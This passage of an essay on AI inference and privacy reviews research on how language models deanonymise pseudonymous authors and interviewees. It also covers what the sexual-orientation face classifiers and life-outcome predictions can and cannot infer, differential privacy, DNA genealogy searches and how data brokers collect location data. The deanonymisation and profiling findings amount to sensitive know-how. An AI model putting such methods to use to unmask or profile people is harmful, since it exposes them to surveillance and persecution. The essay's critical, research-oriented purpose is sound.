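Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data to prevent misuse, so others cannot repeat their experiment exactly with newer models. The closest substitute is a second experiment by Wen and Li. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves in question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, and kept those sessions out of the agents' search results. The best five of 15 model configurations identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's supervision.

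The agents' searches found the right person for at most 53 percent of the interviews. When they did, the models identified that person 91 percent of the time. Agents therefore failed mainly because they had not found the relevant page, rather than because they could not recognise the person on it. Averaged across the configurations, they confidently and correctly named 51 percent of professors but only 6 percent of actors. Wen and Li attribute the gap to the public record, in which a professor's employer, field and publications together identify one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast.

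Small changes to the data also greatly reduced accuracy. On 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, automatically masking names, places and similar entities reduced average accuracy from 75 percent to 62 percent. Replacing the speaker's revealing details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34 percent, while altering less than 1 percent of the characters. This replacement method requires more knowledge than most publishers of data have, because the researchers started from a list of each person's true attributes.

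### Recognising an author from one text

Writing style can also reveal who is behind a pseudonym. Stylometry identifies authors from measurable habits such as sentence length, punctuation and word choice. It traditionally needs a list of suspects and samples of their writing.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested whether an agent could draw up a list of possible authors without being given candidates. They gave it news articles without bylines and asked for 20 names for each. When the agent used web search and the model's own knowledge, its list included the real author for 1.2 percent of the articles. With a database of journalists' earlier work that the researchers had assembled, the figure rose to 78.1 percent. Both tests used GPT-4.1, so the improvement came from the data and from having it in searchable form.

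Much newer models can identify authors without the database. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the author of a single text without web access, a list of suspects or writing samples. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, but one of the researchers had access to them as a former programme chair. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55 percent of the time. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55 to 76 percent.

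The model used content as well as style. In a separate set of published reviews, it identified 80 percent of reviewers who cited their own work and 17 percent of those who did not. Its stated confidence also helped indicate which answers were likely to be wrong. On recent public texts, 87 percent of the answers it gave with a stated confidence of at least 25 percent were right.

These results still depended on data, because the model's training included a great deal of public writing. The model was more accurate for people whose writing it had probably seen more of. Fable 5.2 named the username behind 31 percent of new Reddit comments. The figure was 69 percent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13 percent for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 2 percent for those with none.

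Better inference also helped. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, named the username behind 17 percent of the same comments. Desai and colleagues also asked models to rate how familiar they were with each account, and varied how long the models could reason. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8 percent at the lowest setting to 38 percent at the highest. For very familiar accounts, it stayed near 88 percent. For unfamiliar ones, it stayed at zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8 percent. Extra reasoning therefore helped most when the model had a little data about a person.

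The Reddit test measured only whether a comment could be matched to the account that posted it, which does not establish the person's legal identity. It did not test whether comments from a throwaway account could be linked to the same person's main account. Identifying who wrote the conference reviews is closer to identifying a real person behind a pseudonym, although the reviewers are researchers who publish under their own names.

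The finding still makes it harder to restrict data separately from models. A person who rents such a model benefits from an archive they never collected, bought or compelled anyone to hand over. Deleting old posts keeps them from future collectors but doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them.

### Anonymised court rulings

AI failed most clearly on Swiss court rulings. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tried to identify people in 7,673 anonymised rulings of the Federal Supreme Court, and the court helped check the answers. Their models identified one person. The researchers tried GPT-4 on only the 50 most promising rulings, and it replied that the person's name was not in the text.

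GPT-4 did much better on Wikipedia biographies with the names removed, getting at least part of the name right 71 percent of the time. The subjects of those biographies are well known, and its training data probably included text about them. Most people in court rulings are obscure, and the court removes other details as well as names.

To find out what the models lacked, the researchers used seven rulings that they had matched to people by hand, using news reports. No model could name anyone from the rulings alone. When given access to about 1,700 news articles, including roughly 100 related to each case, GPT-4 identified 5 of the 7 people, though it gave only one full name. The older GPT-3.5 identified 4. No single article contained enough information to make the link, so the models had to combine several.

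Lack of data kept the model from identifying most of these seven people, since the same model identified none without the articles and five with them. But the researchers had made the task easier by choosing articles about people whose names they already knew. An outsider would have to search a full news archive for reports matching thousands of rulings, most of which may have none. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with the models of 2026, which have memorized more and can run such searches themselves.

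## Where does inference fail?

A determined attacker could supply the news reports that GPT-4 lacked in the Swiss court cases. Other inferences may fail even with plenty of records and the best available model. If these include the inferences agencies most want, such as who will commit a violent crime, the inference thesis is too strong.

### "Everything from everything"

Privacy law in the US, the EU, Canada and China gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. These categories protect very little if a model can infer someone's religion from their electricity use or mouse clicks, and the legal scholar Daniel Solove has proposed regulating by harm and risk instead. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call giving up on data categories altogether "privacy nihilism". They argue that it rests on an exaggerated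 belief that AI can infer "everything from everything".

Their main criticism is "conceptual overfitting". A statistical model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. In conceptual overfitting, developers fit a complicated idea, such as depression or political orientation, to whatever data they have, without saying what the idea consists of or why the data should be relevant to it.

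Engelmann and Nissenbaum trace the problem through three stages of a model's development. In data collection, developers use the data that is easiest to get, whether or not it can answer their question. To predict political orientation, for example, they gather Likes, friend counts and anything else on the profiles of users who state a party, and assume that the same patterns hold for users who don't.

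In the second stage, developers produce the ground truth, the labels that a model learns to reproduce. In a 2017 study by Reece and Danforth, online workers filled in a depression questionnaire and shared their Instagram pictures, and a model learned which colours went with which results. The model learned to predict a questionnaire result rather than a diagnosis, for which doctors also use interviews, examinations and a medical history. Some projects base one inference on another, for example by using a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner is walking, and then using the walk to infer an emotion. If each inference were right 80 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, both would be right only 64 percent of the time.

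Developers report a model's accuracy score, often on data they chose themselves, and treat a high score as proof that the model works. Someone still has to choose the cut-off that turns a probability into a label. If the model gives a person an 80 percent chance of depression, that person is labelled depressed when the cut-off is 79 percent and healthy when it is 81 percent.

The criticism is strongest for traits that are hard to define. A home city or an employer is a plain fact, so the criticism barely applies to the experiments that inferred locations from Reddit comments or matched accounts to names. Even for contested traits, a developer's failure to justify a link doesn't prove that the link is absent. Engelmann and Nissenbaum themselves accept that AI inference seriously threatens laws that rely on data categories alone. They would keep the categories but also judge each flow of information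 by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and what conditions apply to it.

### Faces and sexual orientation

One of their examples has attracted unusually close scrutiny. In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a neural network could detect sexual orientation from photographs on a US dating site. Shown one gay man and one straight man, it could tell which was which 81 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for women. People judging the same photographs scored 61 percent for men and 54 percent for women. Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones in the womb give gay people facial features less typical of their sex.

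In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a simpler explanation, that gay and straight people present themselves differently. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians did, while gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight is right 63 percent of the time, if a coin toss settles the cases where both or neither wear it. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, about things like hair length and outdoor work, raises this to 70 percent, almost the network's score.

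Two researchers then tried the task with other photographs. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, used 20,910 pictures from dating sites and reached 68 percent for men and 77 percent for women. When Leuner blurred the pictures so heavily that little but the main colours remained, a new model still scored 63 and 72 percent, so most of the advantage over chance remained without a recognisable face. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked all but a thin border of background in each image, and the border alone still predicted orientation better than chance.

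In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang count both studies as successful replications. Both confirmed that a classifier can beat chance, but they lend little support to the hormonal explanation, because a strip of background contains no information about a person's jaw. One of Leuner's results does count against the simplest version of the alternative. The models gave people the same label after they changed their makeup, glasses, facial hair and camera angle. However, the only people in that test had written the eyeshadow essay and photographed themselves to make the opposite point.

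The original scores are also in dispute. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis in which every score fell below 57 percent once the analysts reshuffled the study's data. Gelman had not checked their work, and the public data differs from the original because Wang and Kosinski removed some variables and added noise to protect the people in it. The later studies used their own photographs, so this dispute doesn't affect their results.

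For privacy, it hardly matters whether a classifier detects bone structure or eyeshadow, as long as it works on the people in danger. The evidence that it would is weak, because the classifiers learned from people who stated their orientation on a dating site and chose how to look there. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an experiment in which human judges identified gay men 58 percent of the time from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52 percent of the time from pictures posted by friends. A police force with passport photographs of men who hide their orientation would probably do much worse than the published scores suggest. It might not fail completely, since Kosinski and others reported in 2024 that they could predict political orientation from expressionless faces even after controlling for self-presentation.

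As with the Facebook Likes, a score on pairs overstates how well a classifier could pick out a minority. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, criticised the research for stripping away social context. According to Leuner, they also objected that a classifier would have to be extremely accurate to be useful on the general population. Under standard statistical assumptions, a score of 81 percent on pairs corresponds to finding about 73 percent of gay people and wrongly flagging about 27 percent of everyone else. In a group of 1,000 people with 60 gay members, roughly the proportion in the eyeshadow survey, the classifier would flag 44 people correctly and 254 wrongly, a precision of 15 percent.

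A classifier can even score well when there is nothing true to detect. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from Google and OpenAI to generate artificial faces that looked "gay" or "straight". Classifiers could then tell the two sets apart 83 to 88 percent of the time. They had learned the image models' stereotypes, and no one could have told this from the score alone.

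### Predicting how lives turn out

Predicting future events is a cleaner test of inference than judging contested traits, because anyone can later check whether the events happened. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families since a child's birth. Hundreds of researchers received thousands of variables covering birth to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship.

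*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models predicted poorly. The organisers scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the best models reached only about 0.2. They were only modestly better than a regression that used four variables chosen by an expert.

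The six outcomes could have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A regression on one variable predicted almost as well as the chosen model, with a median difference in R² of 0.01.

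A few outcomes were much more predictable, including the parents' marital status (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These tend to persist, so an old record predicts them well. For height, a regression that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 matched the best model. An organisation that wants such facts may therefore gain more from obtaining an old file than from improving its model.

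*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), based on interviews with 73 people from 40 of the families, distinguishes two kinds of error that could explain the poor results. Irreducible error remains even if a model makes the best possible use of its information, while more examples or better methods can reduce learning error. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which sets out the plan for a much larger test, notes that some researchers blamed learning error because a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning.

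In that test, called PreFer, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers first used a survey with questions about health, values and plans for children. Some teams then used government registers of family, work, education, tax and housing for the whole population. The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

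| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes | 1,382 | About 6 million |
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Precision of best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of best model | 66% | 64% |

The comparison favors the survey model because births were more common among the people surveyed. When the researchers made births equally common in both datasets, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63. Even so, a model trained on about 1,000 people at least matched one trained on 4 million.

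Adapting newer methods to the registers didn't improve the predictions. One team used life2vec, a neural network that treats a life as a sequence of events, and another used an LLM that read life histories written out as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below an established method based on decision trees. The register model also improved very little when it was trained on more than 100,000 people.

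Data on people's intentions did help. A simple model that used only whether and when people intended to have children scored 0.64, and the researchers' more complex models performed much worse without that information. Combining the two sources raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 for people who had data in both. Chance explains some of the remaining error. Sivak and colleagues simulated chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure, and estimated that a model with perfect information about people's intentions would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey.

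The limit on predicting births was therefore a lack of data about what people wanted, which tax and housing records don't contain. People discuss their plans in private messages, which an LLM can read. A government with access to those messages might predict births better than one with only registers, but PreFer did not test this. Its entries also date from 2024, so they don't show how much models from late 2026 could extract from the same registers.

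### A thousand targets among 100 million

Births are common, whereas the acts that security agencies try to predict are extremely rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100 million will carry out an attack. A system with 99 percent sensitivity (recall) flags 990 of them. If it also has 99 percent specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 99 percent of everyone else, it wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,999,000 people, or about one million. Only about one flagged person in 1,000 is an attacker.

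Real systems are unlikely to come close to those rates. The best register model in PreFer missed 36 percent of the people who had a child and wrongly flagged 9 percent of those who did not. The agency's specificity would have to be about 99.999 percent for even half of its flags to be correct. Rare acts also provide few past cases for a model to learn from.

Analysts would need years to investigate everyone the system flags. An LLM could read the files cheaply, but it would probably repeat many of the same mistakes if it used the same records. A second test with the same error rates but independent evidence would narrow the list to about 980 attackers and 10,000 others. To get that evidence, the agency would need new data, such as messages or travel records, on a million people, nearly all of them innocent.

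Finding the owner of a known account differs from predicting an attack because the account certainly has an owner, and facts about that person already exist. If the posts reveal three unrelated facts that are each true of one person in 1,000, the owner is probably the only person in a population of 100 million who fits all three. An investigator can then check the name against another post or web page. Someone who has not yet decided to attack anyone has left no such facts to find. The advantage disappears when an agency searches millions of accounts for the few that belong to people on its list, which is why the claimed success with one match in 10,000 accounts was so uncertain.

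### Can a model's confidence filter out its errors?

A confidence threshold, like the one used to match accounts, works best if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time.

Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2's stated confidence helped separate its good guesses from its bad ones, which is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to identify authors. But their accuracy figure pools every answer given with at least 25 percent confidence, so it doesn't show whether answers given with 60 percent confidence are right 60 percent of the time.

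Identifying an author is also a favourable case, because each text has one and the researchers knew who it was. Calibration can fail when a model moves to a population with a different base rate. In a test set that is half gay and half straight, the face classifier described above would be correct for 73 percent of the people it flagged as gay, so a stated confidence of 73 percent would be accurate. In the general population, it would be correct for 15 percent of the people it flagged, and nothing in the photographs would reveal the change.

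An agency may never discover that confidence in a prediction about behaviour was misplaced. If it refuses someone a visa because a model predicts violence, it cannot observe what that person would have done in the country. A model's written reasons are not a reliable check either, because the models that located photographs often cited details that were not in the picture.

### When a weak inference is enough

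Many organisations don't need to be right about each individual. Engelmann and Nissenbaum give the example of insurers that use credit scores to set premiums, on the theory that someone who manages money well also drives safely. The insurer profits if this is true on average, even though a careful driver with a poor credit score pays more.

The same logic applies to persecution. If police questioned all 298 people flagged by the face classifier, they would find 44 gay people, whereas questioning 298 people at random would find about 18. A government that doesn't mind questioning the 254 others can therefore use a classifier with 15 percent precision to find more than twice as many gay people with the same number of interviews. Datta and colleagues note that 66 countries criminalise same-sex activity and that six UN member states punish it with death.

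A classifier might do harm even if it didn't work. Leuner argues that the idea that a government can detect sexual orientation is enough to frighten the people it targets. Alexander Todorov, who co-wrote the eyeshadow essay, has warned that talk of reading character from faces may encourage repressive governments to try it. On this view, exposing exaggerated claims about AI protects people only from governments that care whether their tools work.

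False conclusions also harm people who would have had nothing to fear from accurate ones. The 254 people wrongly flagged as gay would face the same interrogation as the 44. The best web-searching agent in the earlier profiling experiment made about seven false claims per person, so a million profiles would contain about seven million, not counting any errors in the brokers' files that an agency might add. A prediction that someone is likely to become violent is much harder to disprove than a wrong address, which a lease can correct, because a peaceful past is consistent with the prediction. Greater accuracy would spare some of these people, but could be disastrous for those the system is meant to find.

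## Does withholding your own data protect you?

Staying out of databases only partly protects a person from accurate or inaccurate predictions of this kind. Posting little helps against a profiler who relies on the person's own posts, as the Reddit experiments showed, but many inferences depend mainly on data about other people.

### The smoker and the insurer

In *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (2011), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gives the example of a smoker named Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer, which knows that she smokes, raises her premiums. It would have done so whether or not Mary took part in the study, because her data alone would not have changed the finding. The finding may also help Mary, who joins a programme to quit smoking.

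The insurer needed one fact about Mary and a general pattern, which it got from strangers. The predictions from Facebook Likes worked the same way, using patterns that came from volunteers but also applied to other users.

Mary could try to hide that she smokes, but other people's disclosures can undermine this too. Suppose 1,000 people apply for insurance, 200 of them smoke, and the insurer offers a discount to anyone who proves that they don't. If 700 of the 800 non-smokers accept, the 300 people who stay silent include all 200 smokers. The insurer can now infer that a silent applicant has a 67 percent chance of being a smoker, up from 20 percent, although no smoker has disclosed anything.

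### An impossible goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict standard for official statistics, under which a disclosure occurs if the statistics help someone determine a person's record "more accurately than is possible without access" (quoted in Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024). *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that even the discovery that smoking causes cancer violates privacy by that standard.

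In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) proved that a useful database cannot meet Dalenius's goal in general. They illustrate the proof with a database that publishes women's average heights by nationality. An attacker knows only that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little about her height by itself, but once the database publishes the Lithuanian average, the attacker can calculate her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

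The general argument can be shown with single digits:

1. A useful database must tell its users something they could not predict. Suppose it will publish the digit 9, and that beforehand every digit seemed equally likely.
2. Someone who knows the data also knows a secret about a patient, such as a diagnosis with the code 4.
3. That person adds 4 and 9 to get 13, and gives the attacker only the last digit, 3. This hint reveals nothing yet, because every diagnosis is still equally likely.
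4. The database publishes 9. Only 4 gives a last digit of 3 when added to 9, so the attacker learns the diagnosis.

The full proof also covers answers that are partly predictable or slightly inaccurate, so adding a little random error to the statistics does not make the goal achievable. Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", because someone has to supply exactly the right hint. Mary's insurer, by contrast, needed only the ordinary knowledge that she smokes.

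### What differential privacy promises

Dwork and Naor therefore recommend a weaker promise, differential privacy, under which the published results must be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let K be the randomised procedure that produces the results. For every set of possible results S:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

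The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the promise is. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing Mary's record can change the probability of any result by at most about 10 percent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of results that would make an insurer reject her if her record is left out. Including it raises that chance to at most about 11 percent.

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes an attack that differential privacy prevents. Someone asks a medical database how many patients have the sickle cell trait, then how many patients not named X have it. Each answer covers a large group, but the difference between them reveals whether X has the trait. Adding random noise to both answers hides the difference. The protection weakens as people ask more questions, and it is weaker for groups. With an ε of 0.1, a given result can be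 up to 2.7 times as likely if ten members of a family are in the data as if none are.

The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Differential privacy doesn't protect Mary from the study's conclusion, and its inventors never intended it to. A dispute over the 2020 census showed this limit. Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and neighbourhoods. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data. The researchers took this as a sign that the new system might not protect everyone.

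Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the system had worked as intended. They argued that the predictions relied on a pattern in the population, and that to call this a privacy violation would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". They are right about what differential privacy promises. But that promise does not help a voter who fears persecution for her ethnicity, because her ethnicity can be predicted without her own census form.

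Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* that the law should draw the same line. Under their proposal, anonymisation rules would cover only what a release reveals about people because their records were included, and would not cover facts about the wider population. The proposal concerns only rules meant to protect the people in a dataset, so other laws could still protect people like Mary.

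### Finding a person through relatives

Other people's data can identify a particular person, and researchers have measured this for DNA. Relatives inherit some of the same stretches of DNA, so anyone who takes a genetic test also discloses something about cousins they may never have met.

Police databases can reveal only close relatives, according to the review *Developments in forensic DNA analysis*. Consumer tests read hundreds of thousands of points in the genome, enough to detect much more distant relatives. Investigators upload a profile from a crime scene to a genealogy site, find people who share some of that DNA, and build family trees until they reach a likely suspect. They then compare the suspect's own DNA with the crime scene sample. The method became famous in 2018, when police used it to arrest a suspect in the Golden State Killer case.

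Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, studied data from 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60 percent of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans* reports that investigators could then use family trees and basic demographic facts to narrow the search to one or two people. A database of about 3 million people, less than 2 percent of the roughly 200 million Americans of European descent, would be enough to identify almost any of them.

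So few people are enough because everyone has many distant relatives. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman has 200 relatives close enough to detect, and that each is in the database independently with probability p. The chance that at least one is there is 1 − (1 − p)^200, whether or not she takes a test herself. If p is 0.5 percent, the chance is 63 percent, and if p is 2 percent, it is 98 percent.

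Finding a relative is only the first step in identifying someone, and Erlich and colleagues' figure is a projection rather than a count of solved cases. But police have kept using the method in more cases. TT's *NFC* (2026) reports that it produced a suspect within months in a Swedish double murder that had gone unsolved for over 20 years. In August 2026, Forensic Magazine's *Genealogy Leads to Suspect in 2004 Murder* described a similar case in Cleveland. Sloan (2026) reports that police in Tallahassee, Florida, are considering the method for other unsolved cases after using it for the first time. Investigators have also used it to identify the dead, including a murdered teenager whose name was unknown for nearly 26 years (Dhandapani and Boyette, 2026).

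These searches support the data thesis because they need a large enough database but no LLM. They also show that exposure through other people's data can do a lot of good.

### The price of someone else's data

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. In *Data and Incentives* (Liang and Madsen, 2020), an insurer learns that Alice and Bob both enjoy extreme sports, so Alice's recent car accident may now count against Bob. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues model the privacy cost in *Too Much Data*. According to Liang and Madsen, people in that model value their privacy, and information about one person directly harms others with correlated traits.

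An invented example shows how this can affect a market. Two sisters, Rosa and Vera, each value keeping a trait private at 10 dollars, and a company would gain 6 dollars from learning each sister's trait. Since 10 is more than 6, it would be better if neither sold her data. But the sisters are so alike that data about one gives the company 80 percent of what it wants to know about the other.

If Rosa sells her data, her sister Vera loses 8 dollars' worth of privacy without doing anything. Refusing to sell would save Vera only the remaining 2 dollars, so she accepts an offer of 3. Rosa makes the same calculation if she expects Vera to sell. The company pays 6 dollars and gains 12, while each sister receives 3 dollars and loses 10. Together, the three are 8 dollars worse off than if nobody had sold.

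Vera's low price is a poor measure of how much she values her privacy, because she is selling only what Rosa's data has not already revealed. Banning the sale would leave each sister 7 dollars better off and cost the company 6 dollars. The case for a ban depends on these amounts, however. If the company gained 15 dollars per trait, the sale would create more value than it destroyed, although the sisters would still lose.

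Liang and Madsen find that shared data can also improve people's behaviour. If Alice and Bob merely commute on the same bad road, the insurer can allow for the road and judge each driver more accurately, which gives both more reason to drive carefully. But if they are alike in some lasting trait, such as recklessness, each driver's own record matters less to the insurer, which gives both less reason to take care. Liang and Madsen conclude that a rule treating all such data alike would be too crude.

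### Adam's tattoo and Ben's arrest

In *Democratic Data*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that privacy law overlooks these effects because it focuses on "vertical" relations between a person and the organisation that collects their data. It gives less attention to "horizontal" relations, which connect that person to everyone who shares a relevant feature with them.

In Viljoen's hypothetical case, Adam, a former gang member, posts a photograph of his tattoo on a site for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang sign, hoping to help identify other members. A company uses such pictures to build a recognition tool for the police, who then detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. A stronger right to refuse collection would not help Ben, because Adam wanted to share the picture and Ben never supplied any data.

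Viljoen also cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people downloaded an app that gave the company Facebook profile information on some 87 million users, or about 320 per download. Copying friends' profiles required access but no inference. The company then used the profiles to train a system for targeting political advertisements at an even larger population.

Viljoen proposes that public institutions decide the purposes of data collection, taking account of everyone it affects. This would give people like Ben a say and could permit useful work such as medical research. But an elected body can approve collection that a minority has good reason to fear, so collective control does not by itself guarantee protection.

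The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff gives people like Mary and Ben a more direct basis for complaint. Under his idea of "predictive privacy", predicting sensitive information about someone from data about many other people is a violation if it is done against their will or without their knowledge. Mary could therefore object to what the insurer later predicts about her, whereas differential privacy only concerns whether her record affected the study.

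### Can people tell what their words reveal?

Most people share some data, but they could try to remove the revealing parts first. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 240 Americans. Each participant read four short artificial comments. For each comment, they judged which of eight attributes an LLM could infer, learned the answer, and then rewrote the comment to hide what the LLM could infer.

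Participants recognised the inferable attribute 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random guessing. They did best on location, at 67 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent. Only 28 percent of their rewrites stopped the model from inferring the attribute, even though they knew which one to hide. ChatGPT's own rewrites did better but still failed 50 percent of the time.

Many participants changed the wording but left the clue in. In one comment, a taxi driver said that people respected "me driving them around more" after the driver turned 30. A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the occupation. Vaguer wording worked better, as when another participant hid Munich by changing its Residenz palace to a "local ghost story spot" and its executed monarch to a man.

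In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37 percent of the time, replacing details with general terms 67 percent, and adding ambiguity 71 percent. These rates are probably too high, because the researchers chose similar numbers of successes and failures. Participants might have taken more care if the secrets had been their own, but real people have to protect many posts at once. If three posts each revealed someone's city, and each rewrite independently had a 28 percent chance of working, all three would succeed only about 2 percent of the time.

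### Refusing alone and refusing together

Limiting a whole database can protect people who gain nothing by withholding only their own data. In the invented DNA example, a woman who never takes a test has a 98 percent chance of being found if 2 percent of her relatives are in the database. If a law or a mass boycott reduced that share to 0.05 percent, her chance of being found would fall to about 10 percent.

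Rules on access can protect people without shrinking the database. Sweden sets strict conditions for police searches. Erlich and colleagues proposed that testing companies add a cryptographic signature to each customer's file, according to Silicon Republic's *Nowhere to hide*. Genealogy sites could then reject any file that did not come unaltered from a testing company, including a profile made from crime scene DNA, but this would work only if the sites enforced it.

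Collective limits on data collection are less effective at preventing people from learning general patterns. A study of smoking needs only a sample of smokers, whereas a genetic search needs data from a relative of the person sought. The Dutch birth predictions suggest that even a small sample can be enough. Preventing anyone from learning such patterns would require stopping nearly all research of this kind, including research that saves lives. Once insurers know that smoking causes cancer, a later rule can't undo that knowledge, and deleting Mary's own records wouldn't change the finding.

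The law can still restrict the other input, the fact that Mary smokes. It could forbid insurers from asking about smoking, buying data on it or rewarding people for disclosing it. Because the rule would cover every applicant, Mary's silence would no longer suggest that she smokes.

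## What do data brokers sell, and is it harmful without AI?

A rule that stopped insurers from asking applicants whether they smoke would achieve little if insurers could buy the answer. Marketing companies have collected this information for years. *What do they know about me?* (Rao, Schaub and Sadeh, 2015) lists the presence of a smoker among the household details these companies record, along with religion, credit rating and the ages of children.

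Data brokers sell both measurements, such as a phone's coordinates, and guesses about people based on the websites they visited. A buyer may need very little analysis to do harm with a measurement, but the accuracy of a guess depends on the inference behind it.

### From a phone to a buyer

Developers who want to earn money from ads often add an advertising company's software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code, to their apps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) explained in an August 2026 investigation that on Android, an SDK gets the same access to a user's location as the app that contains it. Precise location access usually places a phone within about 160 feet, and sometimes within 10 feet.

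EFF examined the data leaving two apps, QR Scanner and GPS Speedometer, which have more than 50 million and 10 million downloads respectively. Both sent precise coordinates to the advertising company BidMachine without showing users a notice. BidMachine replied that it can get a location only if the user has given the app permission, and that app publishers are responsible for consent. But a speedometer app can't work without location, so granting permission is weak evidence that a user agreed to share it with advertisers.

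Advertising companies then auction the space on the user's screen, a process called real-time bidding. They send potential advertisers a bid request that describes the user and can include the phone's location and advertising ID, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Thousands of companies may receive the request. A data broker can join the auction just to copy the requests, and doesn't have to win it. The broker can then sort the requests by advertising ID and sell a history of each phone's movements.

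An app's developer may not know that a broker is getting its users' location data. In 2025, hackers broke into the broker Gravy Analytics and exposed a list of thousands of apps that its location records may have come from. Many of the developers told journalists that they had never dealt with the company. Other developers sell location data to brokers directly. EFF found four advertising SDKs that share location by default. InMobi, which makes one of them, advises developers to leave the setting on because ads with location data usually earn more.

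### What is for sale, and at what price

Brokers sell lists of people, extra details about people the buyer already knows of, and access to audiences. In *Cybercasing 2.0*, Choi, Akkus and colleagues (2018) bought a list of 5,000 "brides to be", with home addresses and wedding dates, for 20 cents a name to see whether a burglar could use it to find homes that would be empty on a known day. They also asked a broker for the postal addresses of 2,824 YouTube users, at 10 cents per match plus a 500-dollar set-up fee. The broker found only nine, so each address cost about 56 dollars.

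Advertisers more often pay to reach a segment, a group of people a broker has given the same label. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) puts the cost of this data at $1.33 per thousand advertisements. Segments can be very specific. A 2021 file from Xandr, an advertising company that Microsoft later owned, listed one called "uk_femalejournalists".

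Location coordinates come directly from the phone, but brokers infer many segments. A broker may label someone female because they visited make-up websites, or older because they read about retirement. Many files mix these guesses with recorded facts. Rao and colleagues examined five profiles from BlueKai, an exchange that combined data from nearly 30 companies. The smallest profile had about 10 entries, and the two largest had about 570 each. The entries ranged from home ownership to a "Credit Card Interest Score", which neither the researchers nor the people profiled could interpret.

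### Journalists, soldiers and a priest

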